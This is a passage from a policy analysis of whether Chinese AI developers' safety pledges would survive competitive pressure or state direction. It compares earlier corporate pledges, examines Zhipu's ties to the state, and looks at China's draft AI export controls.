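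Open weights have political value too. *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, a podcast from the China policy consultancy Trivium China, says about 70 per cent of derivative models on Hugging Face build on Chinese ones. A developer that stops publishing weights gives up some of this influence.

In September 2026 Chinese state media also attacked American calls to slow frontier AI. China Daily called them a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to Channel NewsAsia (2026). A Chinese company that announced a halt the same week would have been in an awkward position. But the editorials criticized American plans for the whole industry, and cautious companies can also cite statements by Chinese officials to support their position. The Straits Times reports that Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control".

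Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology research at Trivium China, thinks a major security incident is the one thing that could change Beijing's view of open-weight releases. Based on how China handled COVID-19, she expects the government would then close things down rather than share what had happened. If she is right, companies would become more cautious because officials ordered them to, and the public would learn little about why.

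### What backs each promise

In the table, a promise counts as resting on the company's word alone unless an outsider can both detect a breach and penalize the company for it. Public criticism does not count as outside enforcement, because Zhipu has missed its deadline for a safety framework by well over a year without any visible penalty.

| Promise | Pledge | What backs it | Company's word alone? |
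|---|---|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-generated content | Seoul | Binding labelling rules | No |
| Protect data and privacy | AIIA | Data and privacy law; customers | No |
| Monitor infrastructure and respond to incidents | AIIA | Cybersecurity law; duty to report serious incidents | No |
| Red-team before release | Both | Security assessment of public services, mainly for content | Partly |
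| Explain what models can do and where their limits lie | Both | Outside tests after release; securities law if the company repeats the claim to investors | Partly |
| Share sensitive details with the home government | Seoul | Duty to report serious incidents | Partly |
| Appoint a safety leader and team | AIIA | CAICT's requests for disclosure, without verification | Mostly |
| Assess severe risks before release | Seoul | Framework 3.0 as a yardstick; outside tests after release | Mostly |
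| Take "appropriate" measures for open source | AIIA | Framework 3.0 as a yardstick | Mostly |
| Prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios | 2025 framework | Framework 3.0 as a yardstick | Mostly |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Seoul | The company's own interest, until it decides to publish them | Yes |
| Study frontier risks and publish the findings | AIIA | Encouragement from CAICT | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework with thresholds | Seoul | Nothing, unless the company tells investors it has done so | Yes |
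| Explain changes of approach in public | Seoul | Nothing | Yes |
| Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the threshold | Seoul | Nothing; a regulator may suspend a public service, but on its own grounds | Yes |

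## What happened to earlier pledges under competition or government pressure

No Chinese company is known to have had to choose between its AI safety pledge and a state program. The nearest evidence comes from companies that faced similar pressure in other countries or in earlier years. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development because it expected competitors to continue, and Google dropped its ban on weapons work. When Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use its models for two purposes, the department blacklisted it. In China, hundreds of internet companies signed a pledge in 2002 that committed them to censorship.

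### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) applied this promise to training. Its ASL-3 standard required strong protection against theft of a model's weights by criminals and other non-state attackers. If a model needed that protection and Anthropic couldn't yet provide it, the company would not train another model of equal or greater capability, and would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

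A footnote to the promise already allowed an exception. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, makes the company's promise to delay depend on its competitors. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither promise applies if Anthropic lacks a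 significant lead and a competitor with such a model lacks strong safety measures.

Anthropic's main reason for changing the promise was what it called a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this "has not yet arisen", so it changed the promise in anticipation of the pressure. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that no company could achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a security standard designed to stop the most capable state hackers, which the think tank RAND, the standard's author, described as "currently not possible".

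These arguments are serious, but they count against any promise to stop unilaterally, including the one in the Seoul commitments. The Seoul text has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic signed it and presented version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as helping to satisfy it. A promise that lapses when the company loses its lead is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, though Anthropic could reply that each signatory sets its own thresholds.

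Anthropic did keep the Seoul promise to explain changes in public, by leaving old versions of its policy online, listing the differences and giving its reasons. It also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In April it added that it might also pause in other situations. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) says the company would "strongly consider" doing so, which is still only a statement of intent.

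Chinese developers face the same competitive pressure, and Moonshot's stated aim on hacking ability already depends on what its competitors release. If Zhipu relaxed the internal threshold it described to the Future of Life Institute, the change would be harder to follow than Anthropic's because outsiders would have no earlier text to compare with the new one.

### Google's ban on weapons work

According to the privacy group EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), Google pledged in 2018 not to develop weapons or certain kinds of surveillance system, and did not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage. Both decisions followed an outcry over the company's work on the program.

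On 4 February 2025, Google withdrew its pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) compares that pledge with its replacement, which promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". It is much harder for outsiders to judge whether Google's oversight of a weapon is appropriate than whether Google has built one.

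Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained the company's new principles in a blog post. They described a "global competition" for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", but did not mention the promises Google had abandoned, according to an AFP report in Fortune (2025).

There is no public evidence that the US government asked for the change. A company that hopes for defence contracts has its own reasons to remove such a ban, and Google later won defence work. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, lists Google among eight companies whose AI the Pentagon had agreed to use in classified systems by May 2026. That was fifteen months after the change, so it fits a commercial motive but doesn't prove one.

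Only part of the Google case applies to China. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the AIIA commitments prohibit military work, so a Chinese signatory has no such ban to remove. But Google replaced its ban with a weaker promise to follow good process, and the AIIA commitments are already closer to that kind of promise because they include no duty to halt.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon

A year later the US government did make an explicit demand. The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic was already a military supplier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic had been the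 first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks.

Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were too unreliable for the weapons and that the surveillance violated fundamental rights. On 26 February 2026, two days after the weaker promise to pause took effect, Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's terms (Fortune, 2026).

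The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The government normally applies that label to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hegseth issued the formal decision on 3 March under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to keep Anthropic's products out of its own work and its contractors' work.

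Anthropic challenged both designations and has won one case so far. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California struck down one designation in August as "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that one government win was enough to put contractors at risk.

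Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. No decision on the request appears to be public. The surviving designation stands for now, and on 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, repeated on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk.

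Anthropic claims that refusing lost it billions of dollars in business, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has confirmed that figure. The company could still afford to refuse. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and its shares closed that day 17 per cent above the offer price.

The refusal may have had less effect on the military than on Anthropic. The Pentagon had other suppliers by May, although it is unclear whether their contracts allow the two disputed uses. It also kept using Anthropic's models in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

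The appeals court's reasoning may matter more for China than the refusal itself. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that the judges did not require hostile intent. They thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. They also gave weight to Anthropic's theoretical ability to change the model through updates.

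A Chinese ministry could have the same worries about a domestic model's refusals and the company's control over updates. It could require a version that refuses fewer requests, and it could take control of updates away from the company. Either step would weaken safeguards that the company had promised to maintain, even if no one declared the pledge void.

It is much less certain that a Chinese company could refuse as Anthropic did. Anthropic published its objections, sued the government, won once, and kept its private customers throughout. No leading Chinese AI developer appears to have publicly refused a military or security agency and then challenged the consequences in court. A company might object in private or work slowly on tasks it disliked, but outsiders would probably never hear about it.

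### The 2002 internet pledge

The Internet Society of China launched its Public Pledge of Self-Regulation and Professional Ethics on 16 March 2002. *New regulations require Internet companies to censor news* (2002), by the press freedom group CPJ, describes the society as a self-regulatory body with close government ties. More than 300 organisations signed within months, according to *China Internet Portals Sign Pact*, an Associated Press report in Government Technology. They included the Chinese-language site of the American company Yahoo.

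Much of the pledge was uncontroversial, such as the commitments to promote internet use and help prevent cybercrime. But signatories also promised not to produce or spread "harmful information that may jeopardize state security and disrupt social stability", which in practice meant content the government considered subversive. Human Rights Watch's *Yahoo! Risks Abusing Rights in China* (2002) warned that Yahoo risked complicity in rights abuses if it remained a signatory.

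Tencent signed the internet pledge on 29 June 2002, along with 20 other companies from Guangdong province, according to its own notice (Tencent, 2002). It signed the AIIA commitments 22 years later. The provincial communications administration helped organise the 2002 event, so a company could presumably have stayed away, but its regulator would have noticed.

The pledge restrained companies on the government's behalf by limiting what they could publish, and it gave them no grounds for refusing an official request. It is hard to say how much the pledge changed, because binding rules on online news arrived at about the same time and companies would have had to censor even without it. It may mainly have shown companies what officials expected and made meeting those expectations look like the industry's own choice.

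Later pledges extended these duties. In a December 2003 pledge on news services, Sina, Sohu, Netease and dozens of other outlets promised to "voluntarily submit to government administration and public supervision", according to CECC, a US commission that monitors human rights and law in China. The Internet Society also wrote a convention for search engines, which applies to its members and to companies that had joined the 2002 pledge, according to DigiChina's translation, *Self-Discipline Convention for Internet Search Engine Services*. A company that signed the 2002 pledge could therefore become subject to terms written later. CAICT has not claimed that the 2025 framework binds AIIA signatories in this way, but the search engine convention is a precedent for such an arrangement.

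Of the four cases, this one is closest in form to the AIIA commitments. Both pledges came from bodies tied to the government, and AIIA's 2019 joint pledge also covered subjects that regulators later took up. The content differs a good deal, since red-teaming and data protection can make a model safer whatever the government's politics. But because *anquan* is a broad word, officials running a state program could leave the AIIA text unchanged and direct most of the testing towards political content.

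### What the cases have in common

| Promise | Pressure | What happened to the promise | Did the company keep the power to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | Competition it expected | Rewritten to depend on competitors | Yes, but it narrowed its promise to use it |
| Google: no AI for weapons or certain surveillance | Competition; possibly defence business | Dropped | Yes, but it no longer promises to use it |
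| Anthropic: no fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance | Direct government demand, then a blacklisting | Resisted | Yes, at a high cost |
| Chinese internet companies: no "harmful information" | Organisers with government ties; binding rules | Served state policy | Very little, and the pledge gave them none |

Google and Anthropic chose to drop or weaken their pledges without a direct government demand, and both cited competition. A Chinese company could do the same before any state program began to absorb it, so dropping a pledge early would not prove that the state had taken control.

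Anthropic's two decisions in the same week suggest that how much a company stands to lose affects whether it keeps a pledge. Its refusal risked government business, while an unconditional pause could have lost it its position in the whole industry. Google dropped its ban on particular uses without facing any known ultimatum, so such promises may not last longer than promises to stop. Whether a company's leaders are willing to accept a loss probably matters at least as much as how the pledge is worded.

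Four cases can't show how often pledges fail. The press covers broken and disputed promises more than kept ones, so this selection probably makes pledges look weaker than they are. Two of the cases involve the same company. The companies in the three American cases faced courts and a press that Chinese companies don't, and the Chinese case concerned websites, not dangerous technology.

None of these companies had been absorbed into a state program, either. Google and Anthropic still decided what to build and release, and even the internet companies of 2002 ran their own services. A fully absorbed company might no longer make those decisions, even if it were determined to keep its promise.

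## How far the Chinese state already directs these companies

None of the 22 AIIA signatories is known to work inside a closed state AI program. The state owns two of them, and at least two others take state money or sell to the government. Since October 2026, companies have also had to register some overseas transfers of AI technology. That requirement comes close to governing whether a company can release a model, a decision that both pledges leave to the company.

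### Four levels of state direction

State direction of companies falls into four levels, depending on who decides what a company builds, when it must finish, and whether anyone outside may use the result.

| Level | What the state does | Who sets goals and deadlines | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Provides money or computing power, or buys ordinary products | The company | The company |
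| Assigned tasks | Commissions a particular model or system | The state, for that task | The state, for that task |
| Controlling ownership | Holds enough shares to choose the company's leaders | Managers, unless the owner steps in | Managers, unless the owner steps in |
| Merger into a closed program | Takes over the laboratory, its staff and its computers | The state | The state |

A company need not move through the levels of this scale in order. A private developer could build a model for the army, while a state-owned one might never be assigned such work. Controlling state ownership ranks above assigned tasks because the state can then replace managers who object, even if it seldom does. Only a merger puts the whole company into a state-directed program. The scale does not include ordinary regulation.

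### Zhipu

In July 2026 Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, wrote in a memo to staff that the company's founding principle was that AI should serve national strategic purposes, according to a paraphrase by Bloomberg published in Business Standard. Bloomberg also reported that Tang started the company with state backing and that many Chinese industry leaders hold similar views. Tang argued for open models in the same memo, so he evidently saw no conflict between serving the country and giving the technology away.

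The memo also contains the best public evidence of who sets Zhipu's goals. Tang announced that for two years the company would not pursue short-term income from applications. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists the four priorities he chose instead: long tasks, autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and "extreme safety governance". Officials may have influenced the list, but Tang presented it as the company's own plan.

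The limited ownership figures available suggest the same. When Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, its chairman, Liu Debing, had an interest in 20.82 per cent of the shares and the investment firm Legend Capital in 6.16 per cent, according to the financial data service etnet. The clearest state investors are two Shanghai companies, Pudong Venture Capital and Zhangjiang Group. DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* (2025) reports that they jointly invested 1 billion yuan in July 2025.

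Zhipu's listing price valued it at HK$51.8 billion, or $6.7 billion, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). At that price, the Shanghai investors' 1 billion yuan would buy roughly 2 per cent of the company. They probably paid less per share when they invested six months earlier, so they may have received more, but not close to a controlling stake.

The state's total stake in Zhipu is unclear, because other state-backed funds have also invested and firms such as Legend Capital manage money for investors that may include public bodies. Several small state holdings could add up to a significant minority, but the state would still have less power than a majority owner unless the holders voted together and won over other shareholders.

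Since the listing, Zhipu has raised far more than the Shanghai investors provided:

- The Hong Kong offering brought in about HK$4.9 billion ($625 million) after costs, according to The Bamboo Works' *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return*.
- In September 2026 the company completed financing of around $5 billion, about $2 billion of it from a share placement, as TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) reports.
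- It also plans to raise 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026).

The September financing alone was about 35 times the Shanghai funds' investment. State funds can also buy shares, so this money may not all be private. But a company that can raise this much on the market depends less on any single official backer. It still needs regulators to clear its Shanghai listing.

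Zhipu's government contracts are harder to assess. Osawa reports in *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai's API Sales Surge in First Half* that revenue for the first half of 2026 rose nearly fivefold to 954 million yuan, mostly because of cloud-based model services. That total doesn't separate state customers from private ones. An agency would be assigning Zhipu a task, rather than only supporting it as a city office does by buying a chatbot, if it ordered a new model by a fixed date and decided who could use it. No contract of that type appears to be public.

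In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts the sale of American technology to the companies named. The department said Zhipu was advancing China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The department did not identify a contract, military unit or model in its published reason. The listing is evidence that American officials believed Zhipu's work helped the military, but such help could range from a general contribution to Chinese research to a direct commission.

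Zhipu therefore belongs at the level of support, based on the public evidence. It could have undisclosed assignments, and a military one would be especially likely to stay secret.

### China Mobile and China Telecom's AI company

The state owns controlling stakes in the two telecoms signatories. If state ownership made companies more faithful to a pledge drafted by a ministry's think tank, the effect should be clearest in these two, because their managers answer to the same government.

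Little public evidence distinguishes the two state-owned telecoms signatories from the private ones. CAICT's January 2026 report covers China Mobile's work about as much as that of private signatories such as Tencent and Alibaba, and it isn't clear whether either telecoms company took part in the 2025 disclosure exercise. Neither is known to have published a risk baseline or let outsiders check its safety work, steps that would have set it apart from the private signatories.

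The comparison is also a weak test, because any large company can put the required procedures in place, and neither telecoms company is among the developers whose models have worried foreign testers. State ownership might matter much more if one of them had a dangerous model and the state wanted it released. No such case has become public, and there is no public account of who approves the two companies' releases.

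### Huawei and the other signatories

State direction is hardest to judge at Huawei. The company says its employees own it through a trade union that holds the shares on their behalf, but critics doubt how much control this gives them. Huawei also makes AI chips, which China needs because the United States restricts sales of the best American ones, so the government has strong reasons to support and influence the company. That is an inference from shared interests, and it doesn't show that officials set deadlines for Huawei's own AI models.

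The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the security company 360 as a major vendor to government and business clients. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, has said China needs its own version of Anthropic's Mythos. This is only a proposal, but it would become an assigned task if the government hired 360 to build the model.

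For the remaining private signatories, such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and MiniMax, the public record mainly shows regulation and consultation. Some of the regulation is intrusive; a Straits Times headline reads "China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms". A government that can stop researchers from leaving the country has considerable power over their employer, but travel curbs alone don't determine what the researchers work on.

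### Limits on foreign access to Chinese models

The clearest move toward state control of releases began with private meetings. In July 2026 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the talks, that the commerce ministry had spent about a month talking with leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, about limiting overseas access to AI models. Two of them said the limits could cover both closed models and more open ones. One said officials had also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

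At that stage nobody knew whether the limits would be imposed or how they would work. Reuters found a possible hint in a May meeting of Chinese legal experts, summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. The experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, a security review for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release, or on use abroad, for the most sensitive frontier models.

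The draft that followed on 16 October was milder. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through an API, so a foreign customer could keep using a Chinese model that runs on its developer's servers in China. A developer that wanted to give that customer the model's weights might need a licence.

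According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model's core technology, including its weights, would need a licence if the model met any of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 computing operations. No Chinese model released by 20 October had come close, and the largest had used about a fifth of that.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, but none of Zhipu's.
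- It ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as overall performance, usage or training efficiency. Safety is one of the measures too, so a company could bring a model under the controls by making it unusually safe.

Zhipu's next flagship shows that parameter count is only a loose guide to ability. GLM-5.4 has around 750 billion parameters but runs 28 of its layers twice, which Zhipu claims makes it as capable as models with 2 to 3 trillion, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026). It would be below the size limit, though the top-ten test could still apply to it. In November, the Chinese press also expected a 3-trillion-parameter Zhipu model within weeks, which would be over the limit.

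The draft is fairly lenient on open models. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. For new open-source work, the ministry has promised automatic licences that let an export proceed once the company registers it, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report by the state media outlet Global Times. But *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Akin, notes that the ministry has not published all the details.

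Automatic licences would also be unavailable for banned technologies. These include AI-driven generation of malicious code that passes set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It is unclear whether this covers only specialised tools or also a general model that is very good at hacking. If it covers general models too, the government could forbid the release of a future GLM model outright.

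The comment period on the draft licensing rules ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal on 3 December. But the duty to register took effect on the day of the announcement. Six days later, a social media account tied to the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). No comparable report about Zhipu seems to exist, and there is no evidence that registration is why the company is still holding back GLM-5.4's weights.

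Companies changed their releases before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba published its latest flagship Qwen model without weights and that Tencent removed some hacking functions from Hy4. They place these decisions after the draft rules and link them to a series of signals from Beijing, but they don't quote either company giving that reason. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best weights private.

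### How an export order would move the decision

At present a Chinese developer tests its model, judges the risk and publishes the weights if it wants to. Under a licensing system it would still test the model and judge the risk, but it would then have to apply to the ministry, which could approve the release, delay it or refuse. The company could still decide on its own not to publish.

A ministry order that barred only foreigners from having a model's weights would have almost the same effect as a ban on releasing them openly, because people in any country can copy a file from a public website. The company could still release the weights within China if it could restrict them to known users there.

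Something similar happened in the United States in June 2026, when the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's closed models Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone, according to The Straits Times. The government later lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. Anthropic remained a private company throughout, but for a while it didn't control who could use its products.

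Chinese officials would also weigh different risks from those in a company's safety framework. The commerce ministry says the export controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But in ChinaTalk's view, the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. A ministry with that priority might block a harmless model with a valuable design and allow a dangerous one whose design is already well known.

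ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to rush out large models before the final rules arrive, because technology that is already public is exempt. Rushed releases leave less time for the testing that both pledges require.

None of this amounts to a state-directed program. A licensing office can stop a release, but it doesn't set research goals or deadlines. Licensing would move closer to assigning tasks if officials made licences conditional on a company building something for them, but there is no public sign of that.

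### No announced national AGI program

The Chinese government doesn't appear to have announced a single national project, with its own laboratory, budget and deadline, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many competing companies can carry out the State Council's "AI+" policy, and the export draft controls only what leaves the country. According to Ding and Anderson, an official of the state planning commission promised in early November to speed up work on safety standards and ethical guidelines. None of these official plans merges the companies' laboratories. Tang's plan for AGI research is a company plan, although he talks of national purposes.

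Predictions of a merger come from outside the Chinese government. The best known is probably *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in the United States in April 2025. In it, Beijing nationalises AI research and gathers its best researchers and much of its computing power in one heavily guarded zone. It is a forecast of how an AI race might go, and its account of China isn't based on a leaked plan.

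A secret program is possible, and the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence against a small one. A large one would be harder to hide, because senior researchers would stop publishing, companies would lose computing power they had paid for, and flagship models would stop appearing. In late 2026 Chinese companies were still launching models every few weeks and competing for customers. Travel curbs and export controls would make a merger easier, but a government that only wanted to keep valuable technology at home would adopt them too.

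## Which promises could survive a state-directed program

If the Chinese state took over a company's AI work, many of the company's safety practices could continue even after its promises had lapsed. Red-teaming, for example, needs skilled people, computers and a manager who wants it done. The promises would lapse if the company could no longer keep them, or if their audience could not check whether it had.

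If Zhipu's testers moved to a state laboratory and kept checking each new model for hacking skills with the same tools, the testing would survive but the promise to do it would not. The officials in charge would have signed nothing, so they could cancel the tests without breaking their word, and they would not have to tell anyone. A company's promises could also survive if it stayed on CAICT's list of signatories while the state built its most powerful model elsewhere, but they would then cover only the company's less dangerous products.

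Testing does more for day-to-day safety than the promise to test, since a test can find a flaw no matter who promised to run it. The promise matters when someone wants to stop the testing, because it gives others grounds to object. In the Chinese version of the 2025 framework, which Secrss reproduces, the initiators call self-discipline a key to winning the trust of society (社会信任), while the English version has "the trust of the international community". Both audiences are outside the government. If a company reported only to the ministry running its program, the public could not hold it to its promises.

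### Assumptions and likely outcomes

No signatory is known to have been absorbed, so the outcomes in the table below are conditional. They rest on four assumptions:

- Officials want a powerful model soon, but they also want to stay in control of it.
- They keep the models they commission, and the test results, secret.
- They don't publicly adopt the company's pledges as their own.
- A state owner uses its power over managers when it disagrees with them.

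If officials were less secretive, the disclosure promises would be more likely to survive than the table suggests. If officials publicly adopted the pledges, even a merger might not end the promises, because citizens and foreign governments would have a text to cite.

In the table, "continue" means only that state direction changes little. Zhipu's safety framework, for example, would still be missing. The entries for assigned tasks cover only the commissioned model.

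| Promises | Support | Assigned tasks | Controlling ownership | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and safety staff | Continue | Continue in private | Continue, but the owner can change the priorities | Practice transferred to the state |
| Data and infrastructure security | Continue | Strengthened | Strengthened | Transferred and strengthened, except for privacy from the state |
| Thresholds and the duty to halt | Continue | Transferred to the client, unless the contract lets the company refuse | Transferred when the owner steps in | Ended, though the state may restrict release |
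| Safeguards for open weights | Continue | Mostly unnecessary, because the weights stay private | Continue for models that the owner lets the company publish | Ended, or transferred for any models the state publishes |
| Public disclosure | Continues, and new rules may strengthen it | Ended | Continues for commercial products | Ended |
| International exchange | Continues | Ended, or limited to official channels | Continues with the owner's approval | Transferred to the state |

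### Testing and security

A client that orders a model usually wants proof that it works. A ministry that commissioned a system to help run power stations would probably want it tested for errors and hijacking, and the company's safety team would do much the same work as before. Commitment II already prioritizes fields such as industry and healthcare, where a state client has its own reasons to want reliable models. But the team would report to the client, which could also change the purpose of the tests. An agency that had ordered a hacking tool would thoroughly test the tool's ability to attack systems and treat a high score as a success.

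A controlling owner could enlarge or shrink the safety team. After a merger, existing state bodies could take over the testing. Singer and colleagues report that CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), another state-backed institute, already evaluate models. They test for risks ranging from answers that harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. So testing would probably continue, with officials choosing the mix of tests. The Seoul commitment to consider results from outside evaluators would lose most of its value, because the government would be both developer and evaluator.

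Security is the area most likely to improve. In Framework 3.0, TC260 lists stolen weights and hijacked training runs among the risks to computing infrastructure, and a state that had paid for a model would want to prevent both. The Seoul promise to protect unreleased weights now depends on the company's own interest, but a state client could require that protection by contract.

The government has also begun to treat models and data as matters of national security. According to ChinaTalk, companies are asked for a technology's secrecy grade on the form for registering its export. The draft export rules apply to large models trained on "important data", which The Straits Times describes as information that could endanger national security, the economy or social stability if leaked.

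Customers' privacy is an exception. Under Commitment III, companies promise that nobody can access trade secrets, personal data or uploaded documents without authorisation, but neither the Chinese nor the English text specifies who gives it. A state laboratory that inherited a company's servers could authorise its own access. It might protect customers' files from foreign hackers better than the company did, but customers would lose whatever protection they had from the state.

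### Thresholds and open weights

The Seoul limit on deploying dangerous models would probably survive state direction better than the limit on developing them, because officials may want such a model without wanting the public to have it.

The promise to limit deployment could become a state rule. *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love*, a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report by Huang and Li, describes early talks about a stricter review before release. If reviewers found sensitive technology in a model, officials could make the laboratory delay the release or restrict who could use it. Such a rule would be firmer than anything in the AIIA commitments, because a company couldn't exempt itself. But the officials were also worried about foreign companies copying Chinese methods, so a review might hold back models that were sensitive but not dangerous.

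A replacement for the limit on development is harder to identify. TC260's Framework 3.0 calls for timely action against risks to national security and human survival, but it states this as a principle, without a measurable threshold. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks hacking in the Asia-Pacific region, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees the cyber capabilities of its models as strategic assets. A government with that view might restrict access to a model that breaks into networks while funding the development of a more capable one.

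If the state commissioned a model, the conflict with the company's promise would begin when the company signed the contract. A Seoul signatory could protect its promise by insisting on a clause that let it refuse delivery. If it accepted a fixed delivery date without that clause, it might have to deliver a model it had publicly promised to withhold. Under state ownership, managers could apply the company's threshold until the state objected. After a merger, the company would be run by people who had not made the promise.

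Safeguards for open weights matter only if someone publishes the weights. A state client would probably keep a commissioned model private, so outsiders could not remove its safeguards. They would also find its safety mechanisms hard to audit, which TC260 lists as a weakness of closed models.

A state-directed program would not necessarily end open releases altogether. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models*, Webster (2026) points out that Beijing could already stop them, and infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy, because the state already monitors the internet closely, but he thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests could. Such threats are plausible. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the American security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's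 model against organisations in 14 countries.

A state laboratory might therefore publish older or weaker models and keep its best ones. It could also remove attack skills from the public version, as Moonshot and Tencent have done. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this method balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect". The laboratory could keep the full version for its own use. Removing attack skills would make the public version safer, but it would not replace the Seoul promise, because the state would still have built the dangerous model.

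### Disclosure and international exchange

Secrecy in a state-directed program would threaten public disclosure more than any other promise, although Chinese companies already disclose little. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", according to *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times.

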